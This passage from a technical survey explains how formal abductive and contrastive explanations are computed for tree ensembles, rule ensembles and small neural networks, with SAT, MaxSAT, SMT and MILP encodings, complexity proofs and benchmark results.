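All these figures are for a single AXp per instance. Ignatiev and colleagues also planned to compare full enumeration, but the SMT program could not finish it here with reasonable computing resources, although it had done so in 2020 on the six datasets of the previous section. The 2022 paper gives no enumeration times for MaxSAT either, so it does not show that the new method makes full enumeration practical on the harder datasets.

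### What has built on it since 2022

The 2022 conference slides listed CXps as future work. Izza and colleagues added them in 2026, along with random forests whose trees cast weighted votes. They also measured how much reusing solvers and cores helps. With both kinds of reuse switched on, the program found AXps faster on 98.6% of instances, and 2.6 times faster on average. Since they switched the two off together, the test doesn't show which matters more.

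For CXps, they changed the order in which the program tries rival classes. Many checks in the search for a CXp end with a change of class, and the new class is often the same as in the previous check. The program therefore starts with the classes that recently replaced the original prediction, and has the SAT solver try the values from its last solution first. The average time fell from 24.36 seconds to 3.54 on the waveform-40 dataset, and from 12.71 to 4.40 on karhunen. Waveform-40 has only three classes, so a better order can at most halve the number of maximisations. The rest of the sevenfold speedup must come from avoiding unusually slow calls or from reusing earlier solutions.

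To find a smallest CXp, the solver has to use the objective to minimise the number of changed features, so the comparison of scores has to go back into the hard constraints. Izza and colleagues found that RC2 performed poorly on this problem and sometimes came close to the ten-minute limit. OR-Tools, Google's optimisation software, was faster on nearly all the datasets.

For boosted trees, computing a smallest CXp took 4.30 seconds on average, compared with 1.30 for an ordinary one. The average size fell only from 1.88 features to 1.52, and in 82.6% of cases the ordinary CXp was already as small as possible. The search helped mainly with long explanations, reducing the share of CXps with five or more features from 7.5% to 0.7%.

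Other researchers have taken up the idea to some extent. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, presents MaxSAT as an efficient way to find AXps of boosted trees. But *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026), which extends formal explanations to a model's confidence, still encodes boosted trees in linear real arithmetic. The 2022 paper also called for a standard interface through which programs could reuse any MaxSAT solver between calls. Such an interface now exists, called IPAMIR, and *IGMaxHS* (2024) describes a solver built on it. In November 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues again used MaxSAT on XGBoost models, to find changes that guarantee a different class.

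Almost all the evidence on speed still comes from the method's inventors, who compared it with their own SMT program. The obvious outside competitor is PyXAI, Gilles Audemard and colleagues' toolkit for explaining tree models. Izza and colleagues left PyXAI out of their tests because four of them had found in 2025 that it sometimes returned incorrect or redundant explanations.

The encoding also limits how deep the trees can be. Each leaf needs its own variable and clauses, and a tree can have up to eight leaves at depth 3 and up to 1,024 at depth 10. Izza and colleagues recommend the method for depths up to six and up to 100 trees per class, and consider the encoding intractable with any solver from a depth of about eight to ten.

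## Decision trees, random forests and rule ensembles

Explaining a single decision tree's prediction requires no solver. An input follows one path to a leaf, and the conditions on that path guarantee the class. The features on the path therefore always form a weak AXp, but an AXp often needs only some of them.

The tree below is adapted from a fictional bank example in *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2023). The applicant has a decent income, no criminal record, low education and missed payments. The last column lists the features the applicant would have to change to reach each approval.

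| Path | Decision | To change |
|---|---|---|
| low income, education not low | approve | income, education |
| low income, low education, no missed payments | approve | income, payments |
| low income, low education, missed payments | refuse | |
| decent income, criminal record | refuse | |
| decent income, no record, education not low | approve | education |
| decent income, no record, low education, no missed payments | approve | payments |
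| decent income, no record, low education, missed payments | refuse | |

The applicant follows the last path, which tests all four features. Yet low education and missed payments are enough for a refusal, whatever the income and the criminal record. The only AXp is {education, payments}.

The last column also shows how to compute explanations in polynomial time. Each set in it is a weak CXp, and every CXp of a tree comes from a leaf of another class, so the minimal sets in the column are exactly the CXps, here {education} and {payments}.

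By duality, a set of features is a weak AXp exactly when it shares a feature with every set in the column. The deletion algorithm can therefore find an AXp by checking this short list instead of calling a solver.

### Other classifiers that need no solver

AXps are also easy to compute for linear classifiers. Suppose an input scores 5 points above the threshold, and four features could lower the score by at most 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. A set of features can be left free as long as its possible losses add up to less than 5. Freeing the two features with the smallest losses could lower the score by at most 3 points, but freeing a third could lower it by 6 or more, so the other two features form an AXp. No AXp is smaller, because freeing features from the smallest loss to the largest frees as many as possible.

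A naive Bayes classifier with two classes becomes linear when you take logarithms of its probabilities, so the same method works. For both linear and naive Bayes classifiers, a program can list the AXps with polynomial time between one and the next.

In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature never lowers the class. For example, a higher income never hurts a loan application. To check whether the fixed features entail class c, it is enough to classify two inputs, one with all free features at their lowest values and one with them all at their highest. If both have class c, so does every input in between.

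### Why forests are harder

A random forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data. In the original version, each tree votes for a class and the forest predicts the class with the most votes. The leaf method does not work for forests because changing the predicted class usually requires several trees to change their votes at once, so a program would have to consider combinations of leaves from different trees.

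Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, proved that no polynomial-time method is likely to exist. Deciding whether a given set of features is an AXp of a majority-vote forest is complete for the class D^P. A problem belongs to D^P if "yes" requires two things, one in NP (a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check) and one in coNP (a "no" has such a proof). Recognising an AXp fits this description:

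- The set must guarantee the class. A single counterexample refutes this, so it is in coNP.
- Dropping any one feature must break the guarantee. One counterexample per feature proves this, so it is in NP.

"Complete" means that every other problem in D^P reduces to this one. The proof starts from a formula made of n terms joined by "or", where each term is a conjunction such as "a and b". For each term, it builds a tree that votes 1 if the term is true and 0 otherwise, and then it adds n − 1 trees that always vote 1. With 2n − 1 trees, class 1 needs n votes to win. The constant trees supply n − 1 of these, so one true term is enough. The forest therefore gives class 1 exactly when the formula is true, and its AXps for class 1 are prime implicants of the formula. Recognising a prime implicant of such a formula was already known to be D^P-complete.

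The formula (a and b) or (not a and c) needs three trees, one of them constant. If a, b and c are all 1, one AXp is {a, b}, which makes the first term true. Another AXp, {b, c}, can't be found from a path in any single tree. It is sufficient because the first tree supplies the missing vote if a = 1, and the second tree does if a = 0.

The theorem concerns recognising an AXp, but finding one is also hard. We can show this by adding a new variable z to every term of the formula and taking an input with class 1. If the original formula is always true, {z} is the only AXp for that input; otherwise, {z} is not an AXp. A fast algorithm for finding an AXp could therefore decide whether a formula of this kind is always true, which is coNP-complete.

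The result extends to boosted trees, because one can convert a forest into a boosted-tree model that makes the same decisions. The conversion copies each tree once per class and gives each leaf a score of 1 if it votes for that copy's class and 0 otherwise.

### Counting votes with clauses

Votes are whole numbers, so the comparison between classes doesn't need real arithmetic. Izza and Marques-Silva used this to encode majority-vote forests for a plain SAT solver. Their example has three trees that predict heart disease:

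- Tree 1 votes yes if the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain.
- Tree 2 votes yes if circulation is poor and weight is above 75.
- Tree 3 looks at blocked arteries if circulation is good and at chest pain if it is poor, and votes yes if the patient has the one it looks at.

A patient with blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70 gets two votes for yes. Let nₜ be true when tree t votes no. The forest changes its answer if at least two of these variables are true:

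(n₁ or n₂) and (n₁ or n₃) and (n₂ or n₃).

Fixing the features "blocked arteries" and "chest pain" makes n₁ false. It also makes n₃ false regardless of circulation, so the middle clause fails and the two features form a weak AXp. Removing either condition alone changes the answer to no, so each feature is a CXp by itself and the pair is the only AXp.

Without extra variables, requiring at least 51 of 100 trees to vote for a class would take about 10²⁹ clauses. The encoding instead uses a cardinality network, a set of clauses with extra variables that sort the votes so that the true ones come first. At least 51 votes are true exactly when the 51st output is true.

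With more than two classes, a rival r has to overtake the predicted class c. In a forest of M trees, the votes for c equal M minus the number of trees that do not vote for c. So r wins if

(votes for r) + (trees that do not vote for c) ≥ M + 1,

or ≥ M if r wins ties. This would take one constraint per rival, but the encoding needs only two, one for rivals that win ties against c and one for those that lose them. Extra variables select which rival's votes go into each.

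Izza and Marques-Silva tested the method on 32 datasets with up to 26 classes, using 100 trees per forest and depths from three to eight. Finding an AXp took less than a second on average for all but three datasets. The slowest average was 2.78 seconds, for karhunen, which has 64 features and ten classes. Their program was faster than Anchor on 8,438 of 8,746 instances.

AXps could be long even when they were quick to compute. The average AXp had 35 of the 64 features for karhunen and 36 of the 60 for sonar, although the sonar AXps took only 0.09 seconds. In 2026, Izza and colleagues found that CXps were much shorter, averaging 10.6 features for karhunen and 7.0 for sonar.

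### Weighted votes

The 2021 encoding doesn't cover the forests that most users train with scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. In these forests, each leaf gives a probability for every class, and the forest averages these probabilities over its trees. In their March 2026 framework, Izza and colleagues treat majority votes, weighted votes and boosted trees as one kind of model, in which every leaf adds a weight to a class (always 1 for a majority vote).

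One of their examples is a forest of three trees for the iris data:

| Tree | Conditions | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sepal length ≤ 5.55, sepal width ≤ 2.75 | 0.307 | 0.615 | 0.076 |
| | sepal length ≤ 5.55, sepal width > 2.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | sepal length > 5.55, petal width ≤ 1.55 | 0.093 | 0.843 | 0.062 |
| | sepal length > 5.55, petal width > 1.55 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.952 |
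| 2 | petal width ≤ 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | petal width > 0.75, petal length ≤ 4.75 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | petal width > 0.75, petal length > 4.75 | 0 | 0.166 | 0.833 |
| 3 | petal width ≤ 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | petal width > 0.75 and ≤ 1.65 | 0 | 0.904 | 0.095 |
| | petal width > 1.65 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.950 |

The voting rule can change both the class and the explanation. Consider a flower with sepal length 5, sepal width 3, petal length 5 and petal width 1. Under majority voting, each species gets one vote, and the predicted class is setosa if ties go to the first class in the list. Changing any one of the four measurements can break the tie in favour of another species, so the only AXp contains all four.

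Under weighted voting, versicolor wins with 1.070, against 1.000 for setosa and 0.928 for virginica. Petal width alone is now an AXp. To check this, a MaxSAT solver maximises each rival's lead over versicolor with petal width fixed at 1, just as it does for boosted trees. The contributions of trees 1, 2 and 3 add up to

- setosa: 1.000 − 0.166 − 0.904 = −0.070
- virginica: 0 + 0.667 − 0.809 = −0.142.

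Neither rival can catch up, whatever the other three measurements.

In tests on weighted forests, MaxSAT found every AXp within a minute, while the SMT program reached the five-minute limit on several instances.

Izza and colleagues also measured how much computation it takes to find a smallest CXp instead of an ordinary one. The table gives averages per instance for both kinds of forest.

| Model | Seconds, CXp | Seconds, smallest CXp | Size, CXp | Size, smallest CXp |
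|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.31 | 1.55 | 3.00 | 1.79 |
| Weighted vote | 3.51 | 18.10 | 3.31 | 1.66 |

Searching longer for the smallest CXp helps more here than for boosted trees, where the ordinary CXp was usually already as small as possible. With weighted votes, the smallest CXp was shorter than the ordinary one in 51% of cases. On karhunen, the average length fell from 8.14 features to 1.46. But on two other datasets, spectf and wpbc, the search took almost a hundred times as long.

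The SAT encoding can also test a majority-vote forest for individual fairness, which requires that changing only protected features, such as race, never changes the class. Equivalently, the protected features must not form a weak CXp for any instance. The solver takes two copies of the forest and looks for two inputs that differ only in protected features but get different classes. Of the four forests tested, only the one for German credit passed. The forest for Ricci, a dataset about public-sector employment, failed despite 100% test accuracy. Each check took less than half a second. A failure means that at least one such pair exists, but it does not measure how often real people are affected.

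### Majoritary reasons

In 2022, Gilles Audemard and colleagues proposed the majoritary reason, a kind of explanation for forests that is easier to compute. It is a minimal set of features whose values fix the votes of more than half of the trees, with each tree considered separately. To check a set of features, a program applies the leaf method to each tree and counts the trees whose votes are fixed. Deletion can then find a majoritary reason in polynomial time.

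However, a majoritary reason may contain features that an AXp does not need. Suppose the earlier formula is changed to (a and b) or (not a and b), and a and b are both 1. Then {b} is an AXp, because one of the two terms is always true when b is 1. But the tree that supplies the deciding vote depends on a, so fixing b alone fixes the output of only the constant tree. The only majoritary reason is therefore {a, b}.

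Audemard and colleagues use MaxSAT to find the smallest majoritary reason, which in this example is still twice as long as the AXp. Izza and colleagues warn against confusing majoritary reasons with AXps, and note that the method was designed for forests with two classes and yes/no features. Every majoritary reason is a weak AXp, so a program can start from one and call the solver only to check the features in it.

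### A checker built for tree ensembles

Törnblom and colleagues keep the exact guarantee but replace the general-purpose solver with their own checker. It lets the free features take any value, finds the lowest and highest score each tree can still give, and adds up these bounds. If the bounds settle the class, the check is finished. Otherwise, the checker picks a tree, splits the possible inputs by that tree's leaves, and repeats the calculation for each part. Once it has split on every tree, the scores are exact. Splitting removes the kind of overestimate seen with the virginica iris, where the two versicolor trees reached their highest scores at different sepal widths.

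On a set of problems from earlier research, Törnblom and colleagues used their checker to compute AXps 2,400 times faster overall than the best existing method. The number of splits still grows exponentially in the worst case. Izza and colleagues did not include this checker in their 2026 experiments, so those results don't show whether MaxSAT is now as fast.

The speed made it possible to list all the AXps for some predictions, and several of these predictions had more than 100,000. Only a small share of the AXps had the minimum size. To find a smallest one, the researchers changed MARCO so that it skips any proposal larger than the smallest AXp found so far. This took about half as long as listing them all. The search can also minimize the total weight of the features instead of their number, so that a hospital could prefer explanations that patients understand, but in the experiments every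 feature had the same weight.

### Rules instead of trees

Because tree encodings grow quickly with depth, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, suggest training a rule ensemble instead. This is a list of if-then rules, each of which adds a score to a class when its conditions hold. The user sets the number of rules in advance, and longer rules don't increase it. The encoding is also simpler because it doesn't need a constraint that selects exactly one leaf per tree.

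Their iris example has default scores of −0.31356 for setosa, −0.29661 for versicolor and −0.38136 for virginica, plus these rules:

- If petal length ≤ 2.45, add 0.38446 to setosa and −0.20587 to versicolor.
- If petal length > 2.45, add −0.20329 to setosa.
- If petal length > 5.05 and sepal width > 2.75, add −0.20348 to versicolor.
- If petal width > 1.75, add 0.65852 to virginica.

The flower (5.1, 3.5, 1.4, 0.2) is again a setosa, with a score of 0.07090. Its only AXp is {petal length, petal width}. Hu and colleagues incorrectly give {petal length} as an AXp. If petal width rises to 2, virginica scores 0.27716 and becomes the prediction.

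A MaxSAT solver can handle these scores as it does for trees. The alternative is to put the comparison back into the constraints and use a SAT solver, which requires whole-number weights. Hu and colleagues round the scores to one or two decimal places and multiply them by 10 or 100. Let h₁ be true when petal length is at most 2.45, h₄ when it is greater, and h₃ when petal width exceeds 1.75. Then virginica at least ties with setosa if

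66h₃ + 20h₄ ≥ 38h₁ + 7 (two decimals), or

7h₃ + 2h₄ ≥ 4h₁ + 1 (one decimal).

Encoding larger numbers takes far more clauses, so rounding to one decimal makes the problem easier to solve. But rounding also produces a slightly different classifier, and the guarantee applies only to the rounded one. A bank would therefore have to use the rounded model for its decisions as well as its explanations.

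On 21 tabular datasets, the rule ensembles averaged 130 distinct rules and the boosted trees averaged 401 distinct paths, with almost the same test accuracy (93.1% and 93.3%). With MaxSAT, finding an AXp took 0.09 seconds on average for rules and 0.72 for trees. Rounding the rules to two decimals and using SAT reduced the time for rules to 0.02 seconds and lowered their accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

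The harder test was MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The researchers explained 100 images with several models of each kind. The table gives results for a tree model with depth six and 20 trees per class, and a rule model with up to six conditions per rule and 1,500 rules per class. The average times include only the images explained within two hours.

| Model | Scores | Solver | Test accuracy | Images finished | Average seconds |
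|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | full | MaxSAT | 95.7% | 100 | 3,025 |
| Trees | two decimals | SAT | 95.7% | 68 | 2,278 |
| Trees | one decimal | SAT | 95.7% | 100 | 39 |
| Rules | full | MaxSAT | 95.6% | 100 | 4,262 |
| Rules | two decimals | SAT | 95.6% | 100 | 568 |
| Rules | one decimal | SAT | 93.3% | 100 | 26 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the advantage of rules, which is large when scores are rounded to two decimals. At full precision, however, this rule model was slower to explain than the trees. Most of the improvement on MNIST comes from rounding and the switch to SAT, which also benefit trees. Rounding the tree model to one decimal made explanations 78 times faster with no loss of accuracy, while the rule model lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. For someone who already has a boosted-tree model of this size, rounding its scores may be a better first step than replacing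 it with rules.

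## Small neural networks encoded exactly

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. In many networks this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, a), which keeps a positive sum a and replaces a negative one with 0. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Everything except the ReLU is linear, so an encoding only has to handle the ReLU separately. Many networks convert the final scores to probabilities, but the encoding can omit this step because it doesn't change which score is highest.

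### One hidden unit

This network has three inputs and one hidden unit, h:

h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), score = h + x₃ − 0.5.

The network gives class 1 if the score is positive and class 0 otherwise. For 0/1 inputs, h is 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore positive exactly when (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ is true, so the network computes the eight-row function from the first section.

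For a MILP solver, Ignatiev and colleagues (2018) used an encoding by Matteo Fischetti and Jason Jo. It splits the sum into a positive part h and a negative part g, and a 0/1 variable z decides which of them may differ from zero:

x₁ + x₂ − 1 = h − g, h ≥ 0, g ≥ 0,

if z = 1 then h ≤ 0, and if z = 0 then g ≤ 0.

Modern MILP solvers accept such "if" constraints directly. Bounds on the sum can also replace them. With inputs between 0 and 1, the sum lies between −1 and 1, so h ≤ 1 − z and g ≤ z have the same effect.

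For an SMT solver, the unit becomes a choice between two cases:

(x₁ + x₂ > 1 and h = x₁ + x₂ − 1) or (x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and h = 0).

Both encodings are exact, since they allow h to take only the value that the network computes.

The instance (1, 0, 0) has class 0. To check whether {2, 3} is a weak AXp, the solver fixes x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0 and maximises the score. The sum x₁ − 1 can't exceed 0, so h = 0 and the score is −0.5 for every value of x₁, which makes {2, 3} a weak AXp. If feature 2 is also free, setting x₁ = x₂ = 1 raises h to 1 and the score to 0.5, so fixing feature 3 alone is not enough. Both maxima stay the same if the features can take any value from 0 to 1, although a truth table could not list all those inputs.

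Loose bounds can make even this small problem harder. A MILP solver usually starts by letting z take fractional values, which gives an easier problem and an upper limit on the score. With x₂ = x₃ = 0 and the bounds above, z = 0.5 lets h reach 0.5, so the limit is 0, just low enough to rule out class 1. If the bounds on the sum were −10 and 10 instead, h could reach 5 and the limit would be 4.5. The solver would then have to try z = 0 and z = 1 separately.

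The check takes longer as the number of units grows, because each unit can be "on" or "off" and n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of settings, about a million for 20 units and a quadrillion for 50. Once every unit is set, the whole network is linear, and the check is a linear program solvable in polynomial time. Solvers can skip many combinations because fixed inputs often leave a unit only one possible setting. But as deletion frees more features, the sums range more widely and more units can switch. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange proved in 2021 that questions of this kind are NP-complete even for very simple networks.

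### The founding experiment

Ignatiev and colleagues tested their method on 12 public datasets with 9 to 32 features. Each network had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units and an accuracy of at least 92%. The solvers were CPLEX for MILP and Yices2 for SMT, which had beaten three other SMT solvers in preliminary tests. They ran each method on a laptop and gave it 30 minutes to explain every instance of a dataset.

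The table shows seven of the datasets. Sizes are averages, and times are average seconds per instance with the longest in brackets.

| Dataset | Features | AXp size | SMT | MILP | Smallest AXp size | MILP, smallest AXp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 0.04 (0.10) | 0.13 (0.37) | 3.46 | 0.25 (1.77) |
| heart-statlog | 13 | 8.13 | 0.13 (0.89) | 0.15 (0.38) | 7.09 | 1.01 (8.12) |
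| breast-cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 0.65 (6.11) | 0.20 (0.41) | 4.86 | 0.41 (1.81) |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.07 (0.26) | 0.06 (0.20) | 9.39 | 2.89 (22.23) |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 3.32 (60.74) | 0.32 (0.60) | 7.89 | 5.14 (39.06) |
| australian | 14 | 8.79 | 1.38 (17.00) | 0.33 (1.43) | not finished | not finished |
| backache | 32 | 19.28 | 5.08 (22.21) | 0.85 (2.75) | not finished | not finished |

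Ignatiev and colleagues write that MILP consistently outperformed SMT, though SMT was faster on average on two of the 12 datasets, voting and heart-statlog. MILP's advantage was clearer in the worst cases. Its slowest AXp took 2.75 seconds, whereas one SMT run took a minute.

Searching for a smallest AXp brought little benefit. MILP finished this search on nine datasets and SMT on seven. The paper reports that an ordinary AXp contained 60.5% of the features on average and a smallest AXp contained 52.6%, but the 60.5% also includes the three datasets on which the search for smallest AXps failed. On the nine datasets with results for both kinds of AXp, the averages are 58% and 53%.

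The researchers also returned to the congressman whose smallest AXps under the naive Bayes classifier had nine votes. They trained four neural networks on the same data, and the AXps they found for his classification had only three to five votes. The shorter AXps show only that fewer votes are enough to determine these networks' decisions. It doesn't follow that neural networks may generalise better, as the researchers suggest.

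Networks that classify images were much harder to explain. These networks had 15 or 20 hidden units and were trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3, from 784 pixels. Finding an AXp with MILP took 52.86 seconds on average. No SMT solver found one within an hour, and neither kind of solver found a smallest AXp in that time. The AXps contained 64% of the pixels on average, or about 500.

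The order of deletion largely determined what these explanations looked like. Deleting pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right removed the top of the image and kept the bottom, which gave no visible hint of why the digit was a 1 or a 3. Starting with pixels far from the centre, or with dark ones, gave more plausible pictures. Even then, no AXp for the 1 followed the shape of the digit, because a 3 can cover the same area, so ruling out a 3 requires fixing pixels outside the 1.

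Marques-Silva later acknowledged that the field's first experiments raised doubts about whether formal explanations were practical. Faster neural network verifiers already existed in 2018, but Ignatiev and colleagues did not test them because their method needs a solver that can efficiently add and remove constraints between calls. Later researchers used such verifiers, but often proved guarantees only for inputs close to the instance being explained. Others kept guarantees over the whole input domain and changed the kind of explanation or network.

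### Regions from a single proof

An AXp for a network with real-valued inputs is rather narrow because its guarantee covers only the exact values it fixes. If it fixes age at 52, it guarantees nothing at 53. In a tree ensemble, the guarantee extends to every value on the same side of the trees' thresholds, but a network has no such thresholds.

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, instead describe a whole region of inputs, which they compute by Craig interpolation. If formulas A and B contradict each other, a Craig interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that occur in both. Here A fixes every feature at its value in v, and B contains the encoded network, the domains and the requirement that the class differ from c. The interpolant is then true of v, and every input that satisfies it has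 class c.

The one-unit network shows where the region comes from. Take the instance (1, 0, 0) again, with all features ranging from 0 to 1. If the unit is on, a positive score requires x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1.5. Since x₁ is at most 1, this means that

x₂ + x₃ > 0.5.

In the instance, x₂ + x₃ = 0, which is a contradiction. If the unit is off, a positive score requires x₃ > 0.5, which contradicts x₃ = 0. An interpolant can set the bound anywhere between the two sides of these contradictions. The strictest choice, x₂ + x₃ ≤ 0, fixes both features at 0, matching the AXp {2, 3}. The loosest, x₂ + x₃ ≤ 0.5, covers a whole region in which raising x₂ lowers the limit on x₃, a trade-off that no AXp can express.

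Finding the proof takes only one solver call, which is quick because A fixes all the inputs. Labbaf and colleagues tested this on a heart-attack risk model with 13 features and one hidden layer of 50 units. Finding an AXp took 13 calls and 0.08 seconds on average, and finding a region took one call and 0.04 seconds.

However, the regions are hard to read. The average AXp fixed 8.1 features, while the average region needed 51 inequalities. Removing every unnecessary inequality reduced that average to 6.4 but took about eight seconds per instance. For an obesity model with three hidden layers and a digit classifier with 200 hidden units, the researchers could not complete this step for 50 instances within two hours. They also fixed all but two features and plotted the region for the remaining pair. These plots are easy to read, but their guarantee holds only while the other features keep their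 values.

With two hidden layers of 50 units, interpolation's running time stayed fairly stable as images grew from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, while VeriX, a tool that checks one pixel at a time, slowed down sharply. However, interpolation slowed down more than VeriX as the networks grew from one hidden layer to four.

### Using the instance to settle the units

In September 2026, much of the same team addressed the problem of depth in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf et al.). The paper starts from the fact that running the network on v shows which units are on and which are off. A program can use this information in two ways.

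The milder way is to have the solver try each unit's setting at v first, while still allowing it to consider the other setting. The stricter way fixes the setting, so the program encodes only that case and adds the condition for it to the explanation. Wherever these conditions hold, the simplified network computes the same scores as the original, so the guarantee also applies to the original.

In the one-unit network, h is off at (1, 0, 0). Fixing it there reduces the score to x₃ − 0.5 and adds the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. A valid explanation is then

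x₃ ≤ 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

This leaves out some inputs of class 0, such as (1, 0.4, 0), where the unit is on but the score is still −0.1. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 is 0 at the instance, so any increase would switch the unit on. Kolárik and colleagues suggest leaving such borderline units unfixed.

They also tested a hybrid that searches for a similar input of another class, fixes the units that have the same setting for both inputs, and leaves the rest free. The solver can then still explore the changes that matter for moving from one class to the other.

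The tests used three image datasets and two medical ones, with 100 instances each. The networks had 50 units per hidden layer, with up to 14 layers for images and eight for the medical data. The plain encoding from 2025 never finished beyond four layers, even with 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. Guiding alone helped substantially. Fixing every unit was fastest on the medical datasets and on traffic signs, but it timed out on deeper networks for the other two image datasets. Kolárik and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in how their solver handles linear arithmetic. The hybrid was usually the fastest or second fastest.

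Fixing units tended to give larger regions than guiding did, though one might expect smaller ones. On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, every region found by guiding lay inside the one found by fixing all units. These tests used a fairly strict form of interpolation, and the one-unit network shows how fixing a unit can then give a larger region. The strict region x₂ + x₃ ≤ 0 is a line along which only x₁ varies. With the unit fixed, the equally strict choice is x₃ ≤ 0 with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, a triangle that contains the line.

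VeriX was slightly faster on the heart-attack networks but much slower on images. Its explanations took up kilobytes, whereas the new ones could take up megabytes. Formulas that large are for other programs to analyse. For example, the researchers computed how far each pixel of a digit could darken without changing the class.

### Networks designed for few checks

Another option is to choose a network that is easier to explain. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs:

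score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The class is 1 if the score is at least 0. Each function can be a complicated curve, but one feature's effect on the score can't depend on another feature. The hidden unit above, which combines x₁ and x₂, would break this rule.

For a linear classifier, freeing features in order of their possible losses, from smallest to largest, gives a smallest AXp. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to additive networks. A feature's possible loss is now the distance from the current output of its network, fᵢ, to that network's lowest output. The program can't read this off a weight, so it narrows it down by binary search, using a verifier to check whether fᵢ can fall below some value m. The search stops once the order of the features is known, which doesn't require the exact losses. Each check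 involves one small network, and the checks can run in parallel.

A second binary search finds how many features the program can free, starting with those that have the smallest loss. With 23 features, this takes about five checks of the full model, compared with 23 for deletion. The result is again a smallest explanation.

The researchers compared this with deletion in two orders: the dataset's feature order and an order based on how sensitive the output is to each feature. The table gives average sizes and times over 50 instances.

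| Dataset | Features | New method | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 4.00 (36 s) | 16.58 (635 s) | 16.27 (637 s) |
| Credit | 20 | 3.76 (133 s) | 12.42 (474 s) | 3.82 (408 s) |
| FICO HELOC | 23 | 5.59 (318 s) | 15.60 (146 s) | 9.45 (250 s) |

The new method was slower on FICO HELOC, a creditworthiness dataset, but its explanations were much shorter. On the Breast Cancer dataset, deletion's average times exceeded the 600-second limit. Many of those runs probably stopped early, leaving features in the explanation that further checks would have removed.

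People usually interpret additive models by plotting each curve from sampled points. To test how reliable this is, Bassan and colleagues replaced every verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. Each explanation took only five to seven seconds, but the verifier confirmed just 31% of them for Credit and 25% for FICO HELOC.

The algorithm can give guarantees over the whole domain, but the guarantees in these experiments cover only part of it. Bassan and colleagues let each feature move by at most 0.5 on a normalised scale, and by only 0.01 for Breast Cancer. When they raised the Breast Cancer limit to 0.5, the average explanation grew from 4.00 features to 9.76, and the average time rose from 36 seconds to 146.

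## Image networks: explanations that hold within a set distance

An AXp guarantees the class for every input that shares its feature values. For an image, those inputs include pictures that look like television static. This guarantee is so hard to prove that the original experiment was limited to networks with at most 20 hidden units, and the AXps still contained about 500 of 784 pixels. Later methods explain larger image networks by guaranteeing the class for fewer of these inputs, only those that are also within a set distance ε of the image.

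Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues introduced explanations of this kind for text classifiers in 2021. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, gave general definitions. X is a weak AXp within distance ε if

for all x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, then κ(x) = c.

Y is a weak CXp within distance ε if

there exists x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside Y, ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, and κ(x) ≠ c.

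AXps and CXps are again the minimal sets of each kind. The distance ‖x − v‖ can be the largest change to any one feature (l∞), the sum of all the changes (l₁) or the number of features that change (l₀). If the distance is l₀ and ε equals the number of features, the limit excludes nothing, so the original definitions are a special case. Most work on images uses l∞, which lets every free pixel change by up to ε on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

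The duality between AXps and CXps still holds with the distance limit. Its proof uses only two facts. The first is that X is a weak AXp exactly when the remaining features are not a weak CXp, and the second is that adding features to a weak AXp or weak CXp gives another of the same kind. Both remain true because the limit removes the same inputs from both definitions. The limit does introduce a new case, in which no input within ε has another class. There are then no CXps, and the only AXp is the empty set.

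### How the distance changes the explanation

Huang and Marques-Silva use a classifier with three real-valued features. It gives class 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and class 0 otherwise. The instance is (1, 1, 1), with class 1. They work out the AXps without a limit and for l₁ with ε = 1, but the same classifier shows how much depends on the choice of distance:

| ε | AXps under l∞ | AXps under l₁ |
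|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | empty set | empty set |
| 0.35 | {1}, {2}, {3} | empty set |
| 0.45 | {1}, {2, 3} | empty set |
| 0.8 | {1} | {1} |
| 1.5 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1} |
| 2.5 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |

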